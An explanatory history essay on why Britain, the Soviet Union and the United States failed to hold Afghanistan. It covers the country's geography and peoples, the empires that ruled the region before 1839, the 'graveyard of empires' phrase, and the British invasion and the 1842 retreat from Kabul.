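# Why great powers have failed to hold Afghanistan

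## Afghanistan's land and peoples, and what it means to hold a country

Afghanistan is a landlocked, mostly mountainous country of about 650,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of France, between Iran, Central Asia and the Indian subcontinent. Britain invaded it in 1839 and again in 1878, the Soviet Union in 1979, and a coalition led by the United States in 2001. All of them got in with little difficulty, but none kept lasting control through its own troops. In the centuries before 1839, one empire after another ruled the territory, which contradicts the popular explanation that Afghanistan is a "graveyard of empires" nobody has ever conquered. The later failures have much to do with where Afghans live, whom they obey, and who has paid for their governments.

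### Mountains, roads and cities

The main mountain range, the Hindu Kush, runs from the north-east of the country towards the south-west, spreading out like a fan. More than two-thirds of the land is mountain, according to *A Distinct Geography and a Turbulent History*, a chapter from a military history of the country. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *AFGHANISTAN i. Geography* puts the highest peaks of the central section at 4,000 to 5,000 metres and those further east at about 6,000. Two main passes, the Shebar and the Salang, link north and south through the central mountains. Winter closed the passes over the range every year until the 1960s, when engineers finished a tunnel at the Salang. In the east, the Khyber Pass joins Kabul to Peshawar and the plains of what is now Pakistan.

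The eastern mountains are a maze of valleys. Nuristan, a small region near the Pakistani border, has five major valleys running north to south and about thirty side valleys, and troops who control one of them may have no easy way into the next. The south and west are low, dry country, much of it stony or sandy desert, where people farm along the Helmand river and its tributaries. North of the mountains, a plain slopes down to the Amu Darya, the river that forms much of the northern border. Average January temperatures are around 6°C near Kandahar in the south but fall below −15°C in the high central mountains, where blizzards are common.

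The large cities stand in a ring around this massif. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield (2012), in *Centralization/Decentralization in the Dynamics of Afghan History*, counts four historic regions, each with one dominant city: Herat in the west, Kandahar in the south, Balkh (today Mazar-i-Sharif) in the north and Kabul in the east. He traces these regions back 2,500 years, long before the Afghan state. Together they contained nearly all of the area's wealth and its only densely populated land. A modern ring road connects the four cities. An invader who takes them and the roads between them therefore has most of what earlier empires came for, and can easily think the conquest is complete.

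Afghanistan has no coast, so everything a foreign army needs has to cross a neighbour's territory or arrive by air. Few of the country's rivers are navigable, and for a long time it had no railways, partly by choice. Abdur Rahman ruled from 1880 to 1901 as amir, the title of Afghanistan's ruler for most of the period from the 1830s to 1926. He thought it would be folly to allow railways while the country lacked the arms to fight a great power (quoted in Roy, 2020, *Reading the Economic History of Afghanistan*). The lack of transport also kept Afghanistan poor and made it hard for the amir to govern.

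### Peoples, tribes and villages

Nobody knows how many Afghans there are, because there has been no national census for decades. In July 2026 the United Nations mission in Kabul put the population at 48.6 million, while the Taliban's statistics office put it at 37.2 million (KabulNow, *UN Estimates Afghanistan's Population at 48.6 Million*, 2026). The Taliban's office estimates that about 70 percent of the population is rural, 26 percent urban and 4 percent nomadic. The rural share was higher when the Soviet army arrived in 1979. Giustozzi (2008), in *Afghanistan*, estimates that about 85 percent of Afghans lived in the countryside that year.

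His figures for the main peoples in that year are also rough estimates. Pashtuns, who speak Pashto and live mainly in the south and east, made up about half the population. Many more live in Pakistan, because the Durand Line, the border agreed in 1893, runs through Pashtun country. Tajiks, who speak Dari, the Afghan form of Persian, were about a fifth, living in the towns and the countryside of the north and west. Hazaras, about 15 percent, come from the central highlands and are mostly Shia Muslims in a mostly Sunni country. Uzbeks, a Turkic people of the northern plains, were about 9 percent. Several smaller groups made up the rest.

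Outsiders can learn less from these labels than they might expect. The Afghan word for the group a person belongs to, *qawm*, changes its meaning with the situation. Barfield explains that it can refer to close kin, a home village, a regional group of some thousands, or a whole people numbering millions. Smaller groups tend to be more cohesive. Pashtuns alone include populations with quite different politics. Those of the eastern mountains have no hereditary leaders, a strong military tradition and a long record of resisting every government, including those run by other Pashtuns. Those of the irrigated south around Kandahar accept inherited rank and historically accepted the state. Barfield also describes the southerners' military tradition as weak, which is difficult to reconcile with the Taliban, a movement that began near Kandahar, and he warns that generalisations this broad have exceptions.

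Afghan villages could fight an invader without waiting for anyone in Kabul. Most Afghan farmers live in settlements instead of on isolated farms, and they could act together through elders, landlords with followers, assemblies (*jirga* or *shura*), and in some places tribal militias. Until the late nineteenth century there was little or no central policing, so communities kept their own armed men to deal with their neighbours. But Giustozzi also notes that these forces usually came from a cluster of villages or a single valley, and that they could not stay away from home for long unless somebody supplied them with food and cash or they found something to loot.

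Cooperation over wider areas mostly depended on clergy and Sufi orders (Muslim mystical brotherhoods), who could unite communities that had been rivals for generations. The great Pashtun tribal confederacies, the Durrani and the Ghilzai, very rarely acted as single bodies. Local communities were therefore well able to resist, and there was no chief or council whose surrender would have bound the others.

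### A government that lived on outside money

Rulers in Kabul coped by governing unevenly, a method Barfield compares to a Swiss cheese. The state directly governed the cities, the irrigated plains and the trade routes. The holes were mountains and deserts that rarely repaid the cost of administering them. There the state used indirect rule, which means controlling some decisions through a local ruler without governing the place directly, and occasionally sent a punitive expedition. In Barfield's account, most communities in these areas wanted a government in Kabul that would keep the peace and deal with foreigners, but they rebelled when it interfered too much in their own affairs.

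A state like this collects little tax. *The Fragmentation of Afghanistan* (Rubin and Myers, 2002) records the political scientist Barnett Rubin's view that the country is hard both to conquer and to rule because it has few resources, little water and settlements that are far apart, which makes governing it very expensive. Rulers made up the shortfall with money from abroad. Barfield concludes that no Afghan government was ever stable without foreign revenue, in a passage of his 2010 history of the country reprinted in Far Outliers' *Afghan National Budget Sources* (2020). Ahmad Shah Durrani, who founded the Afghan state in 1747, raided India and took tribute from it. The amirs of the nineteenth century accepted regular British subsidies in return for cooperation. Their successors during the Cold War drew aid from Washington and Moscow at the same time.

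"Ever" is probably a little too strong. Nadir Shah, king from 1929 to 1933, took British help to rebuild the army and then, by Giustozzi's account, funded his budgets entirely from internal revenue. He had almost nothing left over for roads or social spending, but his family stayed in power for another four decades. His predecessor Amanullah had lost the British subsidy and did not replace it. He raised taxes and cut the army, but still launched sweeping reforms, and he lost the throne in 1929.

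Economists call a country that relies on unearned foreign income a rentier state, and one common threshold is 40 percent of government revenue. In *The Cost of Support to Afghanistan*, Kate Clark (2020) applies the idea to the republic set up after 2001, where aid covered about 90 percent of government spending for most of the first decade. In 2019 foreign grants still paid for more than 75 percent of all public spending, including off-budget money. A ruler funded this way has little need to tax his people and so little need to bargain with them, and the donors often have more influence over him than his people do.

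A client government is a local government that depends on a foreign power for money, weapons or troops. The share of its budget that comes from that power is only a loose guide to how dependent it is. Najibullah, the last president Moscow backed, got 26 percent of his budget from the Soviets, according to a figure from Rubin cited by TOLOnews. His government still collapsed in 1992 after the funding stopped.

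### Four achievements that are easily confused

"Conquering" Afghanistan can mean entering the country, beating the army that defends its government, getting the population to obey, or leaving behind a government that lasts after the invader's troops have gone. Holding a country means keeping its people obedient to you, or to a government you chose, with a level of spending and casualties you are willing to sustain. Entering the country and beating its army are only first steps toward that.

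In the American war, for example, the United States managed the first two achievements in about two months but never secured the other two. The bombing began in October 2001, and by December the Taliban had lost Kabul, Kandahar and every other major city. Cox (2022), in *Afghanistan*, calls this stage "relatively easy". Over the following years the Taliban regrouped and won back rural territory, even though the American force peaked at more than 100,000. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the government they had supported for two decades fell and the Taliban returned to Kabul.

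Defeating the Afghan army does little to secure the country, partly because the army was only ever a small part of the armed population. Abdur Rahman had about 50,000 soldiers, a formidable force by Afghan standards, yet he complained that every man or woman in the country owned a gun or a sword. Removing the government in Kabul also removes the party with which the villages had reached an understanding, and the invaders have to negotiate all of it again as foreigners. In *What History Can Teach Us about Contemporary Afghanistan*, Barfield adds that London and Moscow both wrongly assumed a successful invasion would by itself defeat the opposition, and expected the troops who stayed to do only garrison duty.

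The fourth achievement does not depend on the third as one might expect. Barfield observes that no ruler installed by an invading army could keep the country stable, while those who took over as the foreigners withdrew did much better. Dost Mohammad ruled for about twenty years after the British, who had deposed him in 1839, let him return. Abdur Rahman died in office in 1901, and Najibullah stayed in power for three years after the Soviet army left. With so few cases this is only a pattern, and all three men had foreign money or weapons for at least part of their reigns. But it does show that a power that fails to hold Afghanistan with its own soldiers can still get some of what it wanted from an Afghan ruler.

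Invaders trying to impose obedience usually face an insurgency, an armed campaign against a government or occupier by fighters who avoid open battle and live among the population. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Counterinsurgency* (2018), the official doctrine of the American armed forces, emphasizes an insurgency's aim, which is to seize, nullify or challenge political control of a region. Counterinsurgency is the military, police and political effort to defeat such a campaign. The doctrine describes two common ways the United States is drawn into one: a partner government asks for help, or the United States removes a hostile government and then has to build a replacement, as it did in 2001. In both cases, success depends on whether the population comes to regard the government as legitimate, which foreign troops have only limited ability to influence.

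Insurgents who are weaker than the army they face need somewhere to recover. The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012) lists mountains, deserts, forests and areas across a border among the places where they can hide and train. A sanctuary is such a place, usually in a neighbouring country, where insurgents can rest, train and recruit without being attacked in force. External support is the money, weapons, training or shelter that a foreign state gives to one side in a war. In Afghanistan, both sides have usually received it. It removes the limit that Giustozzi describes, because village fighters with outside supplies no longer have to go home when their own food runs out.

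The last term, political will, is a government's readiness to keep committing lives, money and attention to a war. American doctrine treats it as part of the campaign. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the doctrine's 2013 edition added a line saying counterinsurgency efforts "must prove worthwhile to the US public". Barfield considers political will the most important factor in the British and Soviet cases. Afghan fighters destroyed a British force in 1842 and won the Battle of Maiwand in 1880, but the British still returned to burn Kabul in 1842 and beat back the insurgency in 1880. In his account, Britain and the Soviet Union withdrew because their governments judged that leaving would serve them better than staying, rather than because of military defeat.

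The claim that the departing powers "lost the will to fight" seems right as a description, but it explains less than it appears to. Insurgents try to increase the burden of staying, and according to the US guide, their campaigns often last more than a decade. A government that gives up after ten years may have had weak will, or it may have had ordinary will but faced an unusually heavy burden for something it did not much need. The claim fits both cases, so it has to be checked against how heavy the war's burden was and how much the country was worth to the power that left.

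### Timeline, 1839–2021

British troops took Kabul in 1839 and put Shah Shuja on the throne. In January 1842 Afghan fighters destroyed the British garrison on the road after it left Kabul. A second British force burned part of the city that autumn and withdrew, and Dost Mohammad became amir again in 1843. Britain invaded a second time in 1878. Abdur Rahman became amir in 1880, but Britain kept control of Afghan foreign policy. The two governments agreed on the Durand Line in 1893, and Britain gave up its control of foreign policy in 1919 after a short third war. A coup ended the monarchy in 1973, and Afghan communists seized power in April 1978. The Soviet army invaded in December 1979, and its last troops left in February 1989. Najibullah's government fell in April 1992, and the Taliban took Kabul in 1996. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban out in late 2001. In February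 2020 the United States signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban, who retook Kabul in August 2021, the month the last American troops left.

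## The empires that ruled Afghanistan before 1839

Afghanistan has probably been called the "graveyard of empires" for only about 25 years. Alexander Hainy-Khaleeli, in Ajam Media Collective's *Why we need to stop calling Afghanistan "The Graveyard of Empires"* (2021), traced the name to Milton Bearden, a former head of the CIA's station in Pakistan, who used it as the title of a *Foreign Affairs* article in late 2001. The journalist Rod Nordland, in *The Empire Stopper* (2017), thought the phrase was too old for anyone to know who coined it, but the Pakistani newspaper Dawn agrees with Hainy-Khaleeli that there is little evidence of it before Bearden.

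The idea predates the wording. Nordland notes that the American novelist James Michener, who visited Afghanistan in 1955, later wrote an Afghan character who predicts that America and Russia will each invade and regret it. In October 2001 the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, threatened the United States with the fate of the British and the Russians.

The phrase "graveyard of empires" spread quickly after 2001. Seth Jones, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, used it in the title of his history of the American war, *In the Graveyard of Empires* (2009). A year later, the journalist Christian Caryl called it "the mother of all clichés" in *Afghanistan Isn't the Graveyard of Empires* and noted its use in media from Russian television to American public radio. In *Afghanistan Demystified* (2011), a review of books on the country for Christianity Today, Paul Miller complained of an echo chamber in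 which authors repeated one another's claim that nobody had ever conquered Afghanistan.

President Biden used the phrase "graveyard of empires" on 16 August 2021, the day after the Taliban entered Kabul, while arguing that more American force would not have produced a stable country. Hainy-Khaleeli objected that this shifted the blame for American failures onto Afghanistan and its people. The SAIS Observer's *The 'Graveyard of Empires' Myth* (2026) accuses Afghan elites of using the phrase to excuse their own failures of government. Geo.tv's *Is Afghanistan really the 'graveyard of empires'?* reported that during the fighting with Pakistan in October 2025, the Taliban's foreign minister advised Pakistan to ask the Soviet Union, America and NATO what happens to those who test Afghan courage. The phrase may survive because it is useful to almost everyone involved.

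The record before 1839 contradicts the belief in its strongest form, which is that the region "has foiled would-be conquerors for millennia" (HistoryNet, 2021).

### Persians, Greeks and Kushans

The Achaemenid Persians ruled the area for about two centuries, from the sixth century BC until Alexander the Great overthrew them. They governed through satraps, provincial governors who collected tribute and raised troops for the king.

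The military historian Bret Devereaux points out in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) that Alexander won in Afghanistan, though many people believe he lost. Alexander arrived in 330 BC and fought hard for about three years there and north of the Amu Darya. When he left for India in 327, according to the ancient historian Arrian, he stationed 13,500 soldiers in Bactria, the northern plain around Balkh. He also founded towns and settled Greek veterans in them. Many of these settlers hated the place, and after his death in 323 thousands of them set off for home, until a Macedonian army stopped them. Enough Greeks remained for a governor of Bactria to break away around 250 BC and found a kingdom. Devereaux dates its end to 100 BC, though nomads had probably overrun Bactria itself some decades earlier. Even by that earlier date, Greeks had ruled the northern plain for nearly 200 years.

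The Kushans, who ruled from the first to the third century AD, grew rich on trade between China and the Mediterranean. Persian dynasties followed. Arab armies arrived in the seventh century and took the north, from Herat to Balkh, and the south around Kandahar, but had much less success in the mountains. According to Barfield's *Afghanistan: A Cultural and Political History* (2010), the region from the Hindu Kush east to Kabul and Peshawar held out against Islam for centuries.

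### From the Ghaznavids to Timur

Some empires began in Afghanistan. In the late tenth century Subuktigin, a Turkish former slave soldier, founded the Ghaznavid dynasty, named after its capital at Ghazni, south-west of Kabul. The Ghurids, from the mountains east of Herat, displaced it in the twelfth century and extended their power into India. In Barfield's account, both dynasties used Afghanistan mainly as a base. Most of their revenue came from India or from Khorasan, the region that is now north-eastern Iran and its borderlands.

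The Mongols under Genghis Khan invaded in 1219–21 and ruled partly by massacre. Conquered cities in this region often revolted once to test whether the new ruler could stay, and rulers usually responded by executing the ringleaders and confiscating their property. Barfield notes that Genghis Khan instead killed the whole population of a rebellious city, so that no city would be left to rebel again. The nomads Barfield lived with in northern Afghanistan in the 1970s still complained about the damage the Mongols had done to the local economy.

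Devereaux credits the Mongols with holding most of Afghanistan for about 150 years, until 1370. This somewhat overstates their control, since the Mongol state in Iran broke up in the 1330s, and for most of the period a local dynasty, the Karts, governed Herat as Mongol vassals. But ruling through vassals was normal for an empire, and Afghans did not drive the Mongols out.

Timur, or Tamerlane, a Turkic conqueror from what is now Uzbekistan, took Herat in the 1380s. His descendants made it one of their capitals and held it until 1507. Only descendants of Genghis Khan could claim supreme rule in the Mongol lands. Timur was not one, so he governed in the name of puppets who were. Under Timur and rulers like him, Turks and slave soldiers commanded the army, while Persian-speaking officials ran the administration. A conqueror could therefore replace the people at the top and keep most of the clerks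 and tax collectors.

### Three empires share the country

From about 1500, three powers divided the land. The Uzbeks held the northern plain. The Mughals, who were about to conquer much of India, held Kabul and the road through the Khyber Pass to Peshawar. The Safavids of Iran held Herat and the lower Helmand. The Mughals and Safavids each ruled Kandahar at times until the Safavids secured it in the mid-seventeenth century.

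Babur, the founder of the Mughal dynasty, was a prince of Timur's family with few previous connections to Kabul. He had lost Samarkand in 1501 and needed another kingdom, and he took Kabul in 1504. His family kept it for 234 years. Tribes in the mountains near the Khyber fought every attempt at direct control, and the Mughals found it cheaper to pay for use of the pass than to fight for it.

The Safavids ruled the Pashtuns of Kandahar and Herat through Pashtun chiefs, some of whom they made governors. The Safavids were Shia and these Pashtuns were Sunni, but Barfield finds that the people of Kandahar preferred the Safavids to the Sunni Mughals because Safavid rule was more accommodating.

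Safavid rule in Kandahar broke down when its demands became heavier. In 1704 the shah sent an army of Georgians to repel a Baluch invasion, and its presence provoked the Ghilzai Pashtuns into a revolt, which the Safavids put down. They deported Mir Wais, a rich Ghilzai chief who had governed Kandahar, to their court at Isfahan, where he saw how weak the government had become. He went home and led a second, successful revolt in 1709. In 1722 his son Mahmud marched on Isfahan with perhaps 15,000 men and no heavy weapons, took the city and deposed the shah.

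The Ghilzai overthrow of the Safavids is probably the best example of Afghans bringing down an empire, yet people who call Afghanistan the "graveyard of empires" rarely mention it. It doesn't fit the usual story very well, because the Safavids were already in rapid military decline and lost their throne in their own capital, not in a war of occupation. The region could also still be conquered. Nadir Shah, a Turkish commander who had taken power in Iran, drove the Ghilzais out of Kandahar and seized Kabul in 1738.

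Nadir Shah's officers murdered him in 1747, and Ahmad Shah Durrani, who had commanded 4,000 of his cavalry, left with much of the treasure and set up an empire in the eastern half of Nadir's territory. At its height the empire reached as far as Kashmir, with an army of about 120,000 and a revenue of about 30 million rupees a year. Barfield compares it to a coat worn inside out, because the Pashtun centre was poor and the outer provinces were rich. Ahmad Shah taxed the Pashtuns lightly, took soldiers from them and got his money from the east. After his son died in 1793, his grandsons fought one another for the throne and the empire lost its outer provinces. Dost Mohammad, who declared himself amir in 1826, started with a revenue of about half a million rupees, and the country Britain invaded in 1839 was a poor remnant of Ahmad Shah's empire.

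### Barfield's explanation of what changed

Barfield calls the Afghanistan of these centuries a "highway of conquest", and thinks it became known as a graveyard of empires only after the mid-nineteenth century. Most conquerors wanted it for the roads to India and Central Asia. Once they had it, attacks by rival states were a much bigger problem than rebellions by the inhabitants. They needed only the cities, the routes between them and the best farmland, which makes up less than 5 percent of the country.

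That farmland has hardly moved in five hundred years, yet the same strategy failed for the British and the Russians. Barfield attributes this to a change in who took part in wars. Under the older dynasties, only men from certain families competed for power. They fought with paid soldiers, slave soldiers and cavalry, and they regarded their subjects as property to win or lose. In 1006 a nomad confederation attacked Balkh, which belonged to Mahmud of Ghazni. The townspeople resisted and lost, and the attackers burned the bazaar. When Mahmud recovered the city, he scolded the townspeople for fighting. "What do subjects have to do with war?" he asked, and he told them to pay taxes in future to whichever king proved stronger.

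A conqueror in this system could become legitimate very quickly by having the preachers at the main mosques name him in the Friday sermon and by minting coins with his title. Muslim jurists were inclined to accept him because they feared civil disorder more than a bad ruler. Barfield compares this to a corporate takeover in which rival teams fight for control of the company, the winners replace the senior managers, and nobody asks the factory workers to join in.

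In 1839 both the British and most of the Afghan elite expected things to go this way. But the occupation alienated people who had never taken part in contests for the throne. British officials took over much of the government, cut the payments that chiefs and clergy lived on, and were not Muslims, so their opponents could call for a holy war. Rural militias outside the ruling family's control did much of the fighting that followed. Afghan rulers learned to call on such fighters against foreigners but refused to share power with them afterwards. Each war therefore left more armed people with a claim on the state, and the Soviet invasion repeated the pattern on a far larger scale.

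I find no better account of why the same valleys behaved so differently in 1650 and 1841, but Barfield sometimes overstates it.

He writes that no Afghan government faced an insurgency before the British came, but in his own book he mentions several tribal rebellions that Ahmad Shah's son had to put down. The evidence is also thin. Court historians wrote most of the early record and took little interest in remote valleys, so village resistance could have gone unrecorded.

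Devereaux argues instead that Afghanistan lost its value to empires. After Portuguese ships reached the Indian Ocean around 1500, trade between Asia and Europe shifted from the overland routes to the sea, and Afghanistan became some of the least valuable land an empire could own, so a foreign power would give it up more easily. But the Mughals and Safavids kept fighting over Kandahar for well over a century after the Portuguese arrived, so neighbours evidently still wanted the country. The argument fits distant powers better, such as Britain, which had reached India by sea and wanted Afghanistan mainly as a buffer against Russia. It helps to explain why modern invaders left, while Barfield's account explains why so many Afghans fought them.

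### What remains true in the phrase

The modern invaders all left, and earlier empires often had only loose control outside the cities. Alexander had trouble with the mountain tribes of the eastern Kunar valley, where American troops struggled more than two thousand years later. Barfield accepts that the mountain Pashtuns can rightly boast that nobody conquered them, but he adds that this was because successive empires chose to go around them or settled for symbolic submission. If holding a country means keeping all its people obedient, probably no ancient empire held the whole of Afghanistan.

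But very few empires in the region would pass that test, and the mountain Pashtuns were not the whole country. Those on the plains around Kandahar and Herat often lived under foreign rulers. The old empires also asked for less, wanting taxes from the plains and safe passage through the mountains, and they did not plan to change how villagers lived. A modern power that wants a government obeyed in every district is attempting something the Mughals did not seriously try in their two centuries in Kabul.

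### Did Afghanistan destroy the British and Soviet empires?

The British Empire lost an army in Afghanistan in 1842 but kept growing for decades. It was close to its greatest extent when it gave up control of Afghan foreign policy in 1919, and historians more commonly attribute its collapse to the Second World War. Devereaux doubts that the retreat from Afghanistan was among the ten things that most weakened the empire even in the late 1910s. Barndollar (2021) argues more broadly that even disaster in Afghanistan has not always meant the end of an empire.

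The Soviet case is stronger, because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, less than three years after its last troops left. Radical Islamists concluded that holy warriors had destroyed a superpower, and Barfield describes how this belief encouraged them to look for new enemies. The war may well have damaged the reputations of the Soviet army and government. But the Soviet Union also had a failing economy and republics that wanted independence, and it could have collapsed even if it had never invaded Afghanistan. Its Afghan client, Najibullah, outlasted it by about four months.

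## Britain's first invasion and the retreat from Kabul, 1839–1842

Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1839 because its officials in India feared Russia. In 1837 a Persian army with Russian backing besieged Herat, and the British took this for a first step towards India. Historians still disagree about whether Russia ever meant to go that far (Mark Cartwright, *Retreat from Kabul in 1842*, 2023). The immediate danger passed when the Persians gave up the siege in September 1838, but Lord Auckland, the Governor-General who ran British India for the East India Company, still went ahead with the invasion.

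### The choice of Shah Shuja

Dost Mohammad had at first wanted an alliance with the British. He hoped they would help him recover Peshawar, which the Sikhs had seized in 1834, but the Sikh ruler was a British ally. According to the National Army Museum's *First Afghan War*, when the British refused, he prepared to talk to a Russian envoy, and Auckland concluded that he was hostile.

Alexander Burnes, the officer who had negotiated with Dost Mohammad in Kabul, still advised a treaty with him. Claude Wade, the British agent at Ludhiana near the Sikh frontier, proposed replacing Dost Mohammad with Shah Shuja, who had been king from 1803 to 1809. William Dalrymple, in *Return of a King*, thinks Wade was partly competing with Burnes. Auckland sided with Wade. After being offered a title and a post in Kabul, Burnes went along with the plan he had opposed.

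Shuja had already tried three times to win back his throne. *Shah Shuja's 'Hidden History' and its Implications for the Historiography of Afghanistan* (Hanifi, 2012) traces his dependence on British money to the pension he received in Ludhiana from 1816. Earlier rulers had also relied on outside money, but Shuja's came from the British, whose troops were about to restore him to the throne.

Auckland announced the plan in the Simla Manifesto of October 1838, which promised that the British army would leave once Shuja was secure (Cartwright, *First Anglo-Afghan War*).

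### Kabul falls, and the army stays

About 20,000 British and Indian troops entered Afghanistan in the spring of 1839. Dost Mohammad had a standing army of only 4,500, and the other Afghan leaders organised no common defence. Supply was a bigger problem than the enemy, and the soldiers were soon on half rations. Kandahar fell in April without a fight.

The fortress of Ghazni, on the road to Kabul, had walls 60 feet high, and the British had no guns heavy enough to breach them. Mohan Lal, a Kashmiri interpreter who worked for Burnes, discovered that one gate was lightly defended, and on 23 July an engineer blew it open with sacks of gunpowder. The British lost about 200 killed and wounded in the assault. Dost Mohammad fled, and Shuja was in Kabul by August. Dost Mohammad resumed fighting in 1840 and beat a small cavalry force on 2 November, but he surrendered two days later and went into exile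 in India.

Under the manifesto, the army should have gone home in 1839. It stayed because, according to John William Kaye's *History of the War in Afghanistan*, the standard Victorian account, Shuja could not govern without British troops. William Macnaghten, the British envoy at Shuja's court and a main author of the plan, realised this within a few weeks of arriving in Kabul. Auckland had reached the same view. Auckland thought five or six regiments would be enough, but reports that Dost Mohammad was gathering support beyond the Hindu Kush persuaded the British to keep most of the Bengal troops as well.

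Their presence made Shuja's position worse. He complained that British officials ran his kingdom and that he was only there for show. Macnaghten admitted as much in a September 1841 letter that Kaye prints. He wrote that Shuja, left alone, would have secured his throne by Afghan methods, but the British had insisted on European ones. Shuja's enemies were therefore still intact, and he had no party of his own.

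### The cost, and the cut in payments to the chiefs

Supporting Shuja cost the Indian treasury at least £1.25 million a year. At the end of 1840 the Secret Committee, which supervised the Company's policy from London, told Auckland that there was "no middle course" between sending a much larger force and leaving Afghanistan altogether and admitting failure. Auckland and the civilians on his council nevertheless kept the occupation going without the reinforcements London thought necessary, and in March 1841 they opened a loan at 5 percent to help pay for it.

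In 1841 the Conservatives, who disliked the intervention in Afghanistan, were about to take power in London. William Macnaghten, the British envoy in Kabul, was already writing that withdrawal would be an atrocity. Britain was therefore seriously considering leaving before anyone had attacked the Kabul garrison.

Under this pressure Macnaghten cut the payments to the chiefs to save money. Kaye thought these should have been the last thing he cut. The cut affected chiefs all around the capital, but the eastern Ghilzais mattered most, because they controlled the passes between Kabul and Jalalabad on the way to India. As Dalrymple explains, every king had paid them to maintain the road and protect the armies and traders who used it. The Ghilzais regarded the payment as what they were owed under an old agreement.

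By early October 1841 the Ghilzai chiefs had left Kabul, plundered a caravan and closed the road. Macnaghten, the British envoy, sent their governor, Humza Khan, to bring them back, although Humza Khan had lost part of his own stipend and, by Macnaghten's account, was behind the revolt. Macnaghten was not very worried. He was about to leave to become governor of Bombay, and he joked that the rebels were "very kind" to rise just when troops were due to march home through the passes. General Robert Sale's brigade set out to clear the road, but had to fight its way through and ended up besieged in Jalalabad, too far away to help Kabul.

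### The camp and its commander

Most of the troops in Kabul lived in a new camp on low ground outside the city. The army's engineers had urged housing them in the Bala Hissar, the fortress above Kabul, and Macnaghten had overcome Shuja's objections, but the barracks there then went to Shuja's harem. The camp was nearly a mile long, with ramparts so low that a horse could get over them. Hills, forts and walled gardens overlooked it on every side. Its food was stored in a small fort outside the walls, and an enemy could cut the path to it by occupying an empty fort nearby. Abraham Roberts, the brigadier who then commanded Shuja's troops, protested when construction began in 1840, but Macnaghten ignored him.

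General William Elphinstone took over command in 1841. He had last seen action at Waterloo in 1815, had never served in India and suffered badly from gout. General William Nott, who was already in Afghanistan and far more capable, was unpopular with Macnaghten and the government in Calcutta. Kaye says Auckland knew about Elphinstone's disabilities when he sent him.

### The rising of November 1841

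On the night of 1 November a group of chiefs met in Kabul. One of them, Abdullah Khan Achakzai, had a grievance against Burnes. In Kaye's account, Burnes had called him a dog and threatened to have the king cut off his ears. Dalrymple says Burnes had seduced Achakzai's mistress. The chiefs agreed to attack Burnes's house in the city the next morning.

Several Afghans, including Shuja's chief minister, warned Burnes to leave. He refused, sent a note to Macnaghten asking for troops and tried to address the crowd from a gallery. Captain Johnson, the paymaster of Shuja's army, estimated that the crowd numbered only about 100 at first. But Johnson's treasury was next door, and the chance of looting it brought many more. The crowd killed Burnes, his brother and another officer, and then emptied the treasury.

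About 6,000 troops were within half an hour's march. Macnaghten told Elphinstone that he expected the trouble to die down, and Elphinstone put off any attack until the next day. Only Shuja tried to stop the rising that morning. He sent one of his own regiments into the city, where it got stuck with its guns in the narrow streets and reportedly lost 200 men. Johnson thought 300 soldiers could have ended the affair in the morning, but that 3,000 would have been too few by the afternoon.

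The rebels soon captured the fort where the British stored their food. Further north, at Charikar, they destroyed a Gurkha regiment. By December the British had about three days' rations and 600 sick and wounded. Macnaghten negotiated with several factions and tried to bribe some of the leaders. Dost Mohammad's son, Akbar Khan, had arrived in Kabul on 25 November. He lured Macnaghten to a meeting on 23 December to expose this double-dealing, and killed him there.

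On 1 January 1842 the British accepted terms for leaving. They promised 1.45 million rupees to the chiefs who were to protect them on the road. Lady Florentia Sale, the wife of the general in Jalalabad, listed the shares in *The Retreat From Cabul*, part of her published journal. One Kabul leader was to receive 600,000 rupees, while the Ghilzai chiefs, whose men lived along the route, were to get 50,000, about 3 percent of the total.

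### The retreat, 6–13 January 1842

The army left on 6 January, with nearly a foot of snow on the ground. Lady Sale rode with it, and most of this account of the first three days comes from her journal. Her son-in-law, Lieutenant Sturt, had spent hours up to his hips in the Kabul river building a bridge out of gun carriages. The river was easy to ford, but the camp followers jostled to use the bridge, and the first mile took two and a half hours. Afghans occupied the camp as the troops left it and fired on the rear guard, which did not get away until sunset. The servants threw down their loads and ran. The army covered six miles that day and lost nearly all its baggage. Most people slept in the snow without tents or food.

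Friendly Afghans had urged the British to get through the Khurd Kabul pass on the first day, whatever the risk. On the second day Elphinstone stopped just short of it, at about one in the afternoon after only five miles, because some of his officers thought it dangerous to go on. At that pace the 90-mile march from Kabul to Jalalabad would have taken more than two weeks, but the troops had started with food for five and a half days. Vincent Eyre, a lieutenant who also kept a diary of the retreat, described the column as a "mingled mob" of soldiers, followers and animals.

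Akbar Khan appeared on 8 January and offered protection in return for money and three officers as hostages. Elphinstone agreed, and the column entered the pass at about midday. Some chiefs rode at the front and had their followers shout to the men on the heights not to fire, but the firing continued. About 3,000 people died there, by Cartwright's figures. Lady Sale was shot in the arm, and Sturt was mortally wounded.

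The next day Akbar took charge of the officers' wives and children, later claiming he did so for their safety. After another heavy attack on 10 January, only about 4,000 of the original 16,500 people remained with the column.

Elphinstone went to talk with Akbar near Jagdalak and became a prisoner. On the evening of 12 January, what remained of his army set off again. Kaye counts about 120 men of the 44th Regiment and 25 artillerymen, still surrounded by camp followers. At the top of the Jagdalak pass they found a barrier of bushes and branches, and as they tried to pull it apart, the Afghans attacked from behind.

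About 20 officers and 45 European soldiers reached Gandamak at daybreak, with no more than two rounds of ammunition each. They refused to give up their weapons, and the Afghans killed nearly all of them. Six other officers had ridden ahead. Sixteen miles from Jalalabad, they stopped to eat bread that villagers offered them, and armed men attacked. Only William Brydon, an army surgeon, reached the town.

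### The numbers, and the legend of one survivor

Lady Sale put the force that left Kabul at about 4,500 fighting men and 12,000 followers, and Kaye gives the same totals. In *The Catastrophe*, a chapter of his history of the Afghan wars, Archibald Forbes divides the soldiers into about 690 Europeans, 2,840 Indian infantry and 970 Indian cavalry. The number of followers is probably a rough estimate. But most of the people on the march were clearly Indian, and Europeans made up about 15 percent of the soldiers.

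Brydon was the first European to reach Jalalabad and the only one to get there without being captured. Other people survived, though he is the only survivor in the popular version and even in Hanifi's account. Afghans took a few men alive at Gandamak. Akbar's hostages and prisoners also lived, except for some who died in captivity, including Elphinstone. Cartwright counts 106 British captives freed that September, and the National Army Museum counts 95.

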